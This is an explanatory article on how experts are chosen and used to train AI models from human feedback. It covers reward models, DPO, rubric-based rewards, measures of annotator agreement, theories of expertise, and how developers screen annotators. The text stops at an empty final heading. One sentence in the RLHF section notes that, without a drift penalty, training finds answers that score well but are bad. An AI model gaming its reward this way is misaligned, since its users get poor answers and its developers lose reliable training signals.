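# Who counts as an expert when AI models are trained on human judgements

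## What are experts asked to do when a model is trained on human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A large language model is first trained to predict text, using a vast body of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but it doesn't yet reliably answer the questions it is given. Developers, the companies and laboratories that train models, then pay people to judge sample answers and use the judgements to adjust the model. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it is still one of the main stages in building a commercial assistant.

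People who compare, rate, correct or write answers to train a model are usually called annotators. Most used to be generalist contractors, but many are now doctors, lawyers, scientists and other professionals, whom developers pay for their specialist knowledge.

### From two answers to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still being updated) divides the method into three steps: train a model that can follow a user's question, collect human preferences and fit a "reward model" to them, then optimise the first model against the reward model.

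Suppose a parent types: "My three-year-old has had a fever and a cough since yesterday. Does she need to see a doctor?" A model trained only to predict text might continue with more posts from a parenting forum. So annotators write good answers to many such prompts, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using about 13,000 prompts for this step in building InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

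Now that the model can answer the parent, the developer has it answer twice. Answer A lists the signs that call for urgent care, such as trouble breathing or unusual drowsiness, and explains how to keep the child comfortable at home. Answer B asks how high the fever is and whether the child is drinking, and gives the same advice on comfort, but names no warning signs. A doctor reads both and marks A as better. This mark, called a preference comparison, records little of the doctor's reasoning. Some early projects let annotators rate the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers still reduced each rating to a choice of one answer before training. If several doctors judge the same pair, the developer also has to combine their marks, for instance by majority vote. Coyne (2026) treats this as a separate step in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

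No developer can put a doctor in front of every answer a model will ever produce, so the comparisons go into building a substitute. A reward model is a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The link between scores and comparisons is a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. If the two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

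$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own.

Training uses the formula to adjust the scores to fit the choices people made. If the untrained reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2, it gives the doctor's choice, A, a probability of only 27%. The developer's software computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of that probability (here 1.31), and changes the model's parameters slightly to raise A's score relative to B's. If the two scores were swapped, the penalty would be 0.31. Repeating this over many thousands of comparisons produces a model that can score answers no annotator has read. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine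 answers to each. Every ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

The reward model is only a rough substitute for human judgement. In a separate test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had been trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. The formula also gives each answer only one score. If half the doctors firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B, the best fit gives both answers the same score, as it would if none of them had a preference.

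In the last step the main model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT this took about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The quantity that the developer maximises is the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this step:

$$\text{score} - \beta \times \text{drift}$$

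The number $\beta$ sets how far the developer lets the model move from the original. Without the penalty, training tends to find odd answers that score well but are bad, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those the annotators saw. No doctor is involved at this stage, but the mark on the fever question still has a small effect on the scores that shape the model's answers about rashes, medicines and much else.

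### The same comparisons without a reward model

The reward model can also drop out. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the penalised objective above and worked out which model would maximise it for any given reward. The solution is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

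$$r = \beta \log \frac{\text{new probability of the answer}}{\text{starting probability of the answer}} + \text{a term that depends only on the question}$$

Answers A and B respond to the same question, so the last term is the same for both and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The preference formula then uses the main model's own probabilities in place of the scores. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of B. The formula then gives an 80% chance that the doctor prefers A. The developer adjusts the main model directly until the predicted chances fit the recorded comparisons, without a scoring model or reinforcement learning.

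Rafailov and colleagues tested this method on models of up to six billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but others have since adopted it. Lambert lists the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 among the models that used it, while NVIDIA kept to reinforcement learning for several of its own. The doctor sees the same pair and makes the same mark under either method, so both raise the same questions about who she is and why her mark should count.

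### Four jobs for an expert

Comparing answers is the least demanding task for experts. Rafailov and colleagues point out that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A doctor, for example, can tell which of two answers is safer even if she couldn't write the ideal answer herself.

Experts have to do more when they write answers themselves. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes the work of Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She now works with Mercor, a data vendor (a company that recruits annotators and sells their judgements to developers). Chiao asks a model questions as a patient would and as a physician would, based on cases from her career. When an answer looks misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a better one.

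Writing rubrics is the job that has grown most in importance. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points, that people or another model use to grade an answer. According to Gold, experts at Mercor write the rubric after consulting others in their field and grade answers with it, and the grades are then used in training. Unlike a record of which answer a doctor preferred, a rubric shows what she was looking for, so other people can read her criteria and object to them.

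Experts are also asked to check other annotators' work and accept, correct or reject it. This needs a standard, commonly a reference label, which is the answer treated as correct. The person who sets the standard does not have to know more than the person being checked. Coyne recounts that OpenAI's researchers assessed applicants for the InstructGPT work partly by how well their rankings matched the researchers' own.

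For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful output. This suited the work, since nearly half the prompts asked for a piece of text that a careful general reader could judge. Models can now do much of that judging. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI judgement at under a cent. In some of the work he surveys, most items go to a model and only the hard ones go to people. Human effort has therefore moved to tasks where a mistake is hard to see without training, such as checking whether a reassuring answer about a feverish child has left out a critical symptom. A market worth billions of dollars has grown up around that work.

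### How a rubric becomes a reward

In mathematics and programming, a developer often doesn't need human judgement, because software can check the final answer or run the code. A rubric, or list of criteria, allows similar automatic scoring for questions that have no single checkable answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each criterion has a weight. A judge model, which is another language model used as a grader, returns 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

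Here is a short invented rubric for the fever question, using the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to criteria labelled essential, important and optional:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names warning signs that need urgent care (essential) | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Asks how high the fever is and whether the child is drinking (important) | 0.7 | not met | met |
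| Explains how to keep the child comfortable (optional) | 0.3 | met | met |
| Reward | | 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65 | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 |

Reinforcement learning then works as before, but uses 0.65 and 0.50 instead of the reward model's scores. An answer that met all three criteria would score 1, so training pushes the model towards an answer better than either of these two.

Much of the expert's judgement lies in how many points each criterion gets. If the rubric's author had also called the second criterion essential, both answers would have scored 1.3 out of 2.3 and A would no longer have been preferred. The preference therefore depends on how much one doctor thinks a follow-up question is worth, even when the facts about fevers stay the same. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge model the whole rubric and having it produce one overall grade. This worked best in their experiments, but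 it makes it harder to trace how much each criterion counted.

Results from Gunjal and colleagues suggest that experts may not have to write the rubrics themselves. They trained a small open model on about 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench, a public test with rubrics written by physicians, and evaluated it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% when trained on the physicians' rubrics, 35.9% on rubrics that a language model generated from a reference answer, and 32.0% on rubrics generated without one. The physicians' rubrics only about matched those generated from reference answers, even though they had some advantage because the final test was graded with the same kind of rubric. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that human guidance is crucial, because the reference answers supplied it. That is a fair reading, but one small model and gaps of one to four points are weak evidence for a general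 rule. If it holds, much of the expert's contribution is in the reference answer, and whoever wrote that answer deserves as much scrutiny as whoever wrote the rubric.

### Training data and test data

Test data should measure a model without changing it, but experts do nearly the same work to produce it as they do for training data, so the two are easy to confuse. Much of the public evidence about expert judgement comes from tests, and developers rarely publish the comparisons and rubrics they use to train commercial models. The best-known example is HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). *PRBench* (2025) is a similar test for law and finance.

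A finding that physicians agree or disagree about the criteria in a test is good evidence about physicians but weaker evidence about any model on the market, because the model's annotators may have had different instructions, less time and different qualifications.

Test material is also used for training. HealthBench was built as a test, and Gunjal and colleagues trained on part of it. This is legitimate as long as the training and test questions stay separate, since a model trained on the grading criteria for a question will do well on that question even if it has learned little about medicine. *GenRubric* (2026), for example, took its training questions from six public datasets, including HealthBench and PRBench, but removed the 600 questions reserved for evaluation and discarded every rubric and reference answer that came with the rest.

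### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which experts who judge the same answers agree with one another. The simplest measure is a percentage. The InstructGPT annotators, for example, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Percentages can mislead because people who guess also agree some of the time, and they agree most of the time when one verdict is much more common than the other.

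Suppose two doctors each label the same 100 answers "safe" or "unsafe", and each marks five as unsafe. They both say "safe" on 91 answers and both say "unsafe" on one. On the remaining eight, one doctor raises an alarm and the other does not. Raw agreement is 92%, which sounds excellent. But two people who each scattered five "unsafe" labels at random would agree on about 90.5% of the answers (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

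$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. On the answers that matter, the low figure is the honest one: at least one doctor saw danger in nine of them, and they agreed about one.

Kappa also has a weakness, which is that its value depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide from 2025, describes several definitions. One assumes that each rater guesses at his or her own usual rate, as above. Another assumes that each rater tosses a fair coin, which fixes chance agreement at 50% and gives the same two doctors a score of 0.84. A kappa reported without its definition of chance is therefore hard to interpret.

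Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing judgements and to graded scales. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and on a graded scale it can give large gaps between ratings more weight than small ones. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its basic form, the ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. If the variance between answers is 4 and the variance from raters and noise is 1, the ICC is 4/5, or 0.8. It falls when raters are erratic or when the answers are all about equally good, so a low ICC does not by itself show that the raters are unreliable.

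None of these measures shows that the experts are right, since two doctors can share a mistake. Coyne adds that agreement is a sensible test only where there is something to converge on, such as a fact or a company's policy. If the aim is to learn how opinion varies, disagreement is part of the result.

### Three questions inside one word

The doctor who preferred answer A was introduced simply as a doctor, and people usually accept the label "expert" with as little scrutiny. The label leaves open whether she is competent at this particular task, since she may be a fine surgeon who has not treated a feverish toddler since her training. It also leaves open who judged her competent. A medical board licensed her, a data vendor accepted her, and a developer may have kept her because her judgements matched its own reference labels, but each was checking for something different.

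The last is who is entitled to decide. Answer A will probably send more parents to hospital, some of them unnecessarily, and answer B will probably miss more sick children. Medical experts can estimate both numbers, but how many unnecessary trips are worth one illness caught early is a different kind of question. Coyne distinguishes three reasons an annotator's view on it might count: it copies the developer's view, it is evidence of a fact, or the annotator has a right to decide. The doctor's mark on answer A looks the same in the data whichever reason applies.

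## What makes someone an expert, and who can tell?

Being an expert is different from having a reputation as one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophy paper on whom laypeople should trust, defines an expert as someone who holds a large body of true beliefs about a field and has the skill to apply them to new questions. Knowing more than most people isn't enough, because if nearly everyone is badly wrong about fevers, someone slightly less wrong is still not an expert. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word, which covers people who know the evidence and the views of leading researchers but whose own conclusions are mostly mistaken. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* reviews later definitions, some of which define an expert by the capacity to help laypeople find things out.

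Goldman's main definition is hard to apply because you have to know which beliefs are true, and people consult experts when they don't know that. Goldman traces the problem to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. A developer with no medical staff has the same problem when hiring doctors as annotators. It has to rely on outward signs: a degree, years in the job, a good reputation among colleagues, a record of being right, a test score, or experience of the situation at issue. Each of these is some evidence of competence but can mislead.

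### What machine-learning researchers mean by "expert"

Researchers who build machine-learning systems often don't state which sign of expertise they relied on. For *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) searched a bibliography of more than six million computer-science publications for titles containing "domain expert", "expert knowledge", "human expert" or "non-expert". They dropped search terms that brought in irrelevant work and excluded books, theses, reviews and position papers, which left 112 papers on developing a machine-learning system. They divided these between them, except for a tenth that both read, and recorded how each paper defined expertise, when the experts took part and what they did.

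Fifty-one of the papers gave no explicit criterion, or only a circular one such as "an expert in biology". For these, Díaz and Smith looked for clues in the design of the research. In one paper the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate, which suggested that the criterion was college-level study. They could find no basis for the label in 29 papers, about a quarter of all the papers, so a reader of those can't tell what sort of person supplied the knowledge.

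When Díaz and Smith could identify why someone counted as an expert, the reason was usually a job or a qualification. They counted profession 31 times, education or certification 30 times and work experience 20 times, and one paper could count under several headings. Their list has no entry for lived experience. The experts' duties were also narrow. Díaz and Smith recorded 44 instances of experts helping to collect data, for example by labelling it, but only four of experts helping to formulate the problem, that is, to decide what the system should predict and how people should use it. In the fever example, this would be like asking doctors which of two answers is better, but not whether a model should answer before it knows the child's age.

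The review covers only papers in English with one of the chosen phrases in the title, and Díaz and Smith call it a snapshot. They give no date range, but their examples go back to 1997, so the review is more informative about older systems than about chat models. The title search may also make the field look more thoughtful about expertise than it is, since a researcher who puts "expert" in a title has presumably thought about the subject more than most.

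Two newer datasets are more specific about their experts. HealthBench, a 2025 medical test, defines them by a licensed profession, although the word "physician" covers both a paediatrician and a pathologist. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) sets a narrower requirement for its test of whether AI-written research reports are accurate. Each annotator needed at least one peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author. Annotators proposed six research questions in that area, an AI system wrote a report on each, and they chose the three they felt most confident about checking. The paper calls the annotators "PhD-level" specialists in some places and PhD students in others, which sound like different levels of seniority.

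They also tested the annotators by making a quarter of the claims in each batch hidden checks with known answers. Working alone, the annotators judged 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained planted errors, so the figure doesn't carry over to ordinary material, where errors are rarer. Even so, only the hidden claims revealed that a publication in exactly the right field didn't guarantee good performance at this job.

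### What a credential certifies

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts take each side, ratings of the experts by qualified people, the experts' interests and biases, and how often they have been right before. The ratings include credentials such as degrees and licences. Goldman treats these as a form of agreement because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods, and know the facts, that the examiners consider fundamental.

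This makes a credential only as good as the body of belief behind it. A medical licence is worth a lot because clinical trials and patients' outcomes have tested much of what medical examiners believe. Astrologers could also set up a board, write an exam and fail the weaker candidates, but the certificate would show only that its holder knew astrology. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, which argued that scientific support for the practitioners' expertise was weak despite their many credentials.

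Even a sound credential covers a broad field and goes out of date. A surgeon may hold the same licence as a children's doctor. Relying on credentials also excludes people who learned elsewhere or in other ways, such as a nurse who has advised worried parents by telephone for twenty years, or a doctor whose foreign qualification the local board doesn't recognise.

### Why two experts may count as one

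If one doctor's word isn't enough, it seems natural to ask a second. How much the second opinion adds depends on how she reached it, and Goldman shows this with a short piece of probability. Suppose a doctor calls 80% of safe answers safe, but also calls 20% of unsafe answers safe. Her verdict of "safe" is then four times as likely if the answer really is safe. For two doctors, X and Y, who both call it safe, the ratio is

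$$\frac{P(X \mid \text{safe})}{P(X \mid \text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, \text{safe})}{P(Y \mid X, \text{unsafe})}$$

where $P(X \mid \text{safe})$ is the chance that X calls a safe answer safe, and $P(Y \mid X, \text{safe})$ is the chance that Y does so too, given that X already has. If Y is equally good and judges independently, the second fraction is also 4 and the product is 16. Someone who started out thinking the answer equally likely to be safe or unsafe should move to 80% after hearing X, and to about 94% after hearing both. If Y simply repeats whatever X says, the second fraction is 1, and the listener should stay at 80% however many more people repeat it.

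Y's agreement adds nothing even if she follows X only 40% of the time, as long as she is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. This can happen even if the two have never met. Goldman thinks people who work in the same field very often share an influence, such as a third expert they both follow. Two doctors who learned the same outdated rule about fevers will agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A colleague's agreement does add evidence if she has examined X's reasons and would have objected to bad ones.

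People also rely on peers' opinions to decide who the experts are. *Expert Status and Performance* (2011) tested this on 123 specialists in medicine, ecology and other life sciences, who rated their own expertise and that of the others in their group, then estimated facts that the researchers could check. People's ratings of themselves had a correlation of 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, so the specialists largely agreed on who the leading figures were. However, these ratings were a poor guide to who gave accurate answers. Peers can recognise things an outsider would miss, such as careful work that never became famous, but relying on their opinions also favours people who are prominent or confident and counts against newcomers and unpopular critics.

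### When practice makes someone better

Years of practice can be a more direct sign of skill, but only in some kinds of work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions under which experience produces intuitions worth trusting. The environment has to be regular, so that the signs a person notices go with particular outcomes, and the person needs long practice with prompt and clear feedback. They agreed on this even though Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the fast and often excellent decisions of people such as fire commanders. Larrick and Feiler likewise argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

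Two doctors might each have ten years' experience treating feverish children. One works in a hospital, where test results often show within hours whether her first impression was right. The other is a family doctor. After she sends a child home, she may hear nothing more, either because the child recovered or because the parents went somewhere else when the child got worse. Both doctors have seen thousands of cases, but only the hospital doctor has regularly learned of her mistakes.

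Annotation gives even less feedback than family practice. A doctor who compares answers all day doesn't find out what any parent did next, and often there is no real parent. If anyone corrects her, it is probably because her judgement differed from a reference label. With practice she will get better at predicting those labels, but this makes her a better annotator only if the labels are good.

In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau compared expert judgement across many occupations. In the research he reviewed, weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters did well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, personnel selectors and stockbrokers did badly. Physicians appeared in both groups. Shanteau attributed the difference largely to the tasks. Experts tend to do well when they judge fairly stable things, meet similar problems repeatedly and get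 feedback, and to do badly when they have to predict human behaviour.

Physicians' mixed record matters for annotation because a single comparison can require both sorts of judgement. A doctor may judge very reliably whether unusual drowsiness is a warning sign, but much less reliably whether a frightened parent will act on a sentence about it. Her years of practice don't show which of these judgements to trust. Selecting experts by length of service also admits people who have repeated the same error for decades and excludes recent graduates who may know the current guidance better.

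### A record of being right

Goldman thinks that past success may be the best evidence a layperson can get that someone is an expert. Many statements that only experts can assess in advance become easy for anyone to check later. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Very few people can work that out now, but anyone standing in the street there on the day will know whether it was correct. Similarly, a customer can check a mechanic's advice about which part to replace by seeing whether the repair works. Someone who repeatedly picks the correct answer out of a vast number of possible ones probably isn't just lucky.

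A few verified records can give us reason to trust many other people. If someone has proved her skill, the people she has trained probably have some of it too, and her opinion of colleagues deserves weight. A credential can therefore be based on more than mutual approval.

Most expert work can't be checked against a later event, as the prediction of an eclipse can. A chest X-ray may show whether a feverish child had pneumonia, but no later event shows which of two answers was better advice. A person's track record also depends on which cases they took on. A specialist who accepts the most difficult patients may have worse results than a mediocre colleague with easy ones, and it can take medical knowledge to see why. Newcomers have no track record, however good they are.

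Without a track record to check, a layperson has to judge experts by their arguments and interests. Listening to a debate can help even if the layperson can't follow the details. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some sign of who knows more. Goldman is wary of this, because a quick and polished speaker can seem better informed than she is. Interests are often easier to find out about. He cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. That gap doesn't prove that any particular researcher was dishonest, and the two groups of sponsors may have chosen different drugs to study, but it is still a good reason to check who funded a study.

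### Measuring skill without an answer key

A developer can create a track record by giving people a test, as Huang and colleagues did with their hidden claims. This works when someone already knows the right answers. If the answer key is wrong, people who know better than the test's author lose marks for answering correctly.

For many judgements no key exists. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a measure for these cases, the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index. They argued that a good judge has to do at least two things, which are to give different scores to different cases, and to give similar scores when similar cases come round again. The index divides one by the other:

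$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}$$

Suppose three doctors rate the safety of three answers from 0 to 10. Each doctor rates every answer twice, some weeks apart, giving six ratings in total. The correct scores are 1, 5 and 9, but the index does not use them.

| | Dangerous answer (correct: 1) | Adequate answer (correct: 5) | Excellent answer (correct: 9) | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS | Average error |
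|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | 1, 2 | 5, 5 | 8, 9 | 24.5 | 0.33 | 73.5 | 0.33 |
| Dr Brown | 9, 8 | 5, 5 | 2, 1 | 24.5 | 0.33 | 73.5 | 5 |
| Dr Clark | 1, 5 | 3, 7 | 5, 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

The calculation follows the version in Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), *Criteria for performance evaluation*. Dr Adams's averages for the three answers are 1.5, 5 and 8.5, and her overall average is 5. The squared distances from 5 are 12.25, 0 and 12.25. Their sum, doubled because she rated each answer twice, is 49, and dividing by 2 (the number of answers minus one) gives a discrimination of 24.5. The squared distances of each rating from her own average for that answer add up to 1, and dividing by 3 (six ratings minus three averages) gives an inconsistency of one third. Dividing discrimination by inconsistency gives 73.5.

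Dr Brown rates the answers in reverse order. Perhaps she rewards a calm and reassuring tone, and the dangerous answer happens to be the most reassuring. Her ratings are as consistent as Dr Adams's correct ones, so her index is exactly the same. Dr Clark's average ratings put the three answers in the right order, but his ratings vary so much that he scores 1, which random ratings could easily produce. A developer who selected annotators by this index alone would keep Brown and drop Clark. Larrick and Feiler illustrate the general problem with an astrologer who reasons consistently, and perhaps eloquently, about things that have no bearing on what will happen.

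Weiss and colleagues accept this, and say that a high index doesn't guarantee that someone did the task correctly. To test how well the index tracks skill, they used two tasks where accuracy could be measured. Twenty students did mental addition and multiplication under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from nine positions. Ranking participants by the index and by accuracy gave correlations of 0.46 for the arithmetic and 0.68 for the golf, where 1 would mean the same order. The index therefore picked up some skill but missed quite a lot, though the samples were small. Closeness to the group's average answer was also strongly related to accuracy in both tasks. That makes sense when most of the group is competent, but closeness to the average can't reveal an error that everyone shares.

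Results in other fields vary. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk of flying in various weather conditions. In their first study, the three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly, and flight experience made no difference. Flight experience did make a difference in a second study with a changed procedure. The first result could mean that the index failed to detect the pilots' skill, or that the pilots were no better at this task than geography students. Choosing between these explanations requires another way to identify the experts. Weiss and colleagues concede that researchers who validate the index have to assume they can already identify the experts, and that this circularity seems unavoidable at an early stage.

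The index isn't enough on its own to select experts, but it is still useful as a quality check. Someone who scores the same answer 2 in March and 9 in April is a poor source of training data, whatever her qualifications.

### Expertise without a profession

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), separated expertise from formal status. They call a person's expertise "contributory" if she can do the work of a field well enough to add to it, and "interactional" if she can discuss it competently with practitioners but can't do it herself. A sociologist who has spent years among physicists may have interactional expertise in physics. Selecting experts by interview is therefore risky, because a fluent interactional expert could do very well in one. Contributory experts may also have no credentials. When radioactive fallout from Chernobyl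 reached Cumbria, in northern England, in 1986, sheep farmers there knew things about the local land and how sheep graze on it that government scientists needed but largely ignored. Collins and Evans count this knowledge as real expertise gained from experience, but they don't think that being affected by a decision makes someone an expert on it.

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) tested a similar idea on data for a machine-learning system that would detect aggression and grief in posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. The work was part of a project on how online exchanges lead to violence. They collected 1,851 tweets with images from 173 users, starting from the network of Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old gang member who had posted more than 27,000 tweets before she died in April 2014. Annotators decided whether each tweet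 showed aggression, loss or substance use.

Two of the four annotators were African American Chicagoans in their twenties, a community member and an outreach worker. A local violence-prevention organisation had picked them for their knowledge of the area's language and gang activity. The researchers showed them how to use the software but did not define the three labels, because they wanted the pair's own understanding. They compared this pair with two well-prepared outsiders, social work students who had worked with young people, one African American and one white. The students got a briefing that drew on the community members' knowledge, spent a week observing twenty of the users on Twitter, and labelled 100 practice posts for a trainer to review.

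The two pairs labelled loss and substance use at broadly similar rates, but the students found aggression in 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets, while the community members found it in 13.4% and 20.3%. In about 95% of the cases where the pairs disagreed about aggression, the community members saw it and the students did not.

Interviews with the community members explained much of the gap. They could tell "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. The pairs disagreed about aggression in 19% of all tweets, but in about 42% of those with a hand gesture in the picture. A hand gesture made no significant difference to whether the students saw aggression. The students disagreed with each other mainly over handguns, whose meaning is easier for an outsider to guess. The community members also recognised a handmade card as the kind people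 send from prison, and drawings of faces as portraits of local rappers who had been killed. Both details were relevant to whether a post was about loss.

Patton and colleagues point out that hiring more students would probably not have revealed any of this. The students' rate of agreement with each other would not have revealed it either. They agreed on whether a tweet was aggressive for 94.3% of the tweets, compared with 86.6% for the community members, but mostly because they so rarely labelled a tweet aggressive. On a correlation measure that allows for this, the students scored 0.23 and the community members 0.54.

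The study can't show how often either pair was right, because the researchers didn't ask the people who wrote the posts what they meant or check the labels against later violence. Four annotators are also too few to represent their groups. The two community members differed considerably from each other, and admitted in interviews that they had sometimes chosen the wrong label by accident. But their readings of the gestures, the card and the portraits are hard to explain unless they knew things the students didn't. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper on the same approach, accordingly treats formerly gang-involved young people as domain experts.

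### Knowledge of a fact and a claim to be heard

Reading gestures better may not fully explain the different rates. Patton and colleagues suggest that the community members may have labelled more posts as aggressive because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they know, whereas for a student it would be a minor inconvenience. The students may have been reluctant to apply a label that fits a stereotype of young Black people. If so, the annotators also differed over how sure one should be before calling a post aggressive, which local knowledge can't settle.

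One way to separate the two is to ask what would show the person was mistaken. If a community member says a gesture insults a rival gang, other people from the neighbourhood could contradict her. She is making a factual claim, and her background is a reason to believe her, just as a medical licence is a reason to believe a doctor. Like a doctor's, her knowledge may be out of date or too narrow, for example if she knows only one neighbourhood.

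She has a different reason to be heard on how many harmless posts a system should flag to catch one real threat, because she and her neighbours will live with both the missed threats and the false alarms. False alarms harm people too. Patton and colleagues describe a case in New York in which misreadings of young Black men's gestures on Facebook contributed to more than 100 arrests, including of people with no part in the crime under investigation. She would have this reason to be heard even if she misread half the gestures, but whether it gives her any right to decide is a separate question.

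A patient who says that an answer humiliated her is the best available witness to how it felt, but this doesn't make her an authority on how most patients would react or whether the treatment it recommended works. Excluding her because she has no medical degree would still lose her account of the experience, which a doctor can't supply.

Parents have a similar role in the fever example. They may know better than a doctor whether the phrase "unusually drowsy" is helpful at three in the morning, when any small child would be drowsy, and a developer can test that by asking enough of them. They are also the people who make unnecessary trips to hospital or fail to make a necessary one. A developer who wants both kinds of information would do better to ask parents separately what they understood from an answer and how many false alarms they would accept, because a single mark for the better answer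 combines the two, as the aggression label did in Chicago.

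## How do developers and data vendors select and check their experts?

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a description of how they had chosen their annotators. OpenAI compared applicants' judgements with those of its own researchers, while Anthropic assessed how well people wrote and then largely let them judge as they saw fit. Data vendors have since added automated interviews, identity checks and monitoring software. Each of these checks measures something easy to observe that the companies hope is associated with good judgement.

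### Two approaches from 2022

OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues describe a screening test with four parts. Applicants flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared both the flags and the rankings with their own. Applicants also wrote answers to some delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7. In the last part, applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI used these statements as a substitute for hiring by demographic group, which it couldn't legally do.

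The researchers set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They weighed the results together and didn't automatically reject everyone who scored below a cut-off.

Testing whether annotators agree with the researchers makes sense if their job is to copy the developer's view, and Coyne treats this kind of test as a clear sign that it is. The test is a poor way to find people who know something the researchers don't, because those people lose marks when they correctly disagree.

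The 75% threshold was also high for judgements of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, in which the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A typical researcher on that project could have fallen short of 75% agreement with a colleague, though the screening items may have been clearer than the summaries.

OpenAI also hired a second group from the same sources without giving them the test, to see whether people who hadn't helped train the model liked its outputs. This group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened annotators. The screening didn't produce an unusually consistent group, though it may have found people who handled delicate prompts well.

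*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic spot-checked crowdworkers' writing but did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of the quality of their judgements. Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on average, when chance would give 50%. A filter like OpenAI's would probably have removed many of these people, and might have changed the model's values as well as its accuracy. Without one, Anthropic got noisier data but still trained models that people preferred to the untrained versions. Collecting many thousands of comparisons makes noise less of a problem, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct errors that most annotators share.

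### The advertisement and the CV

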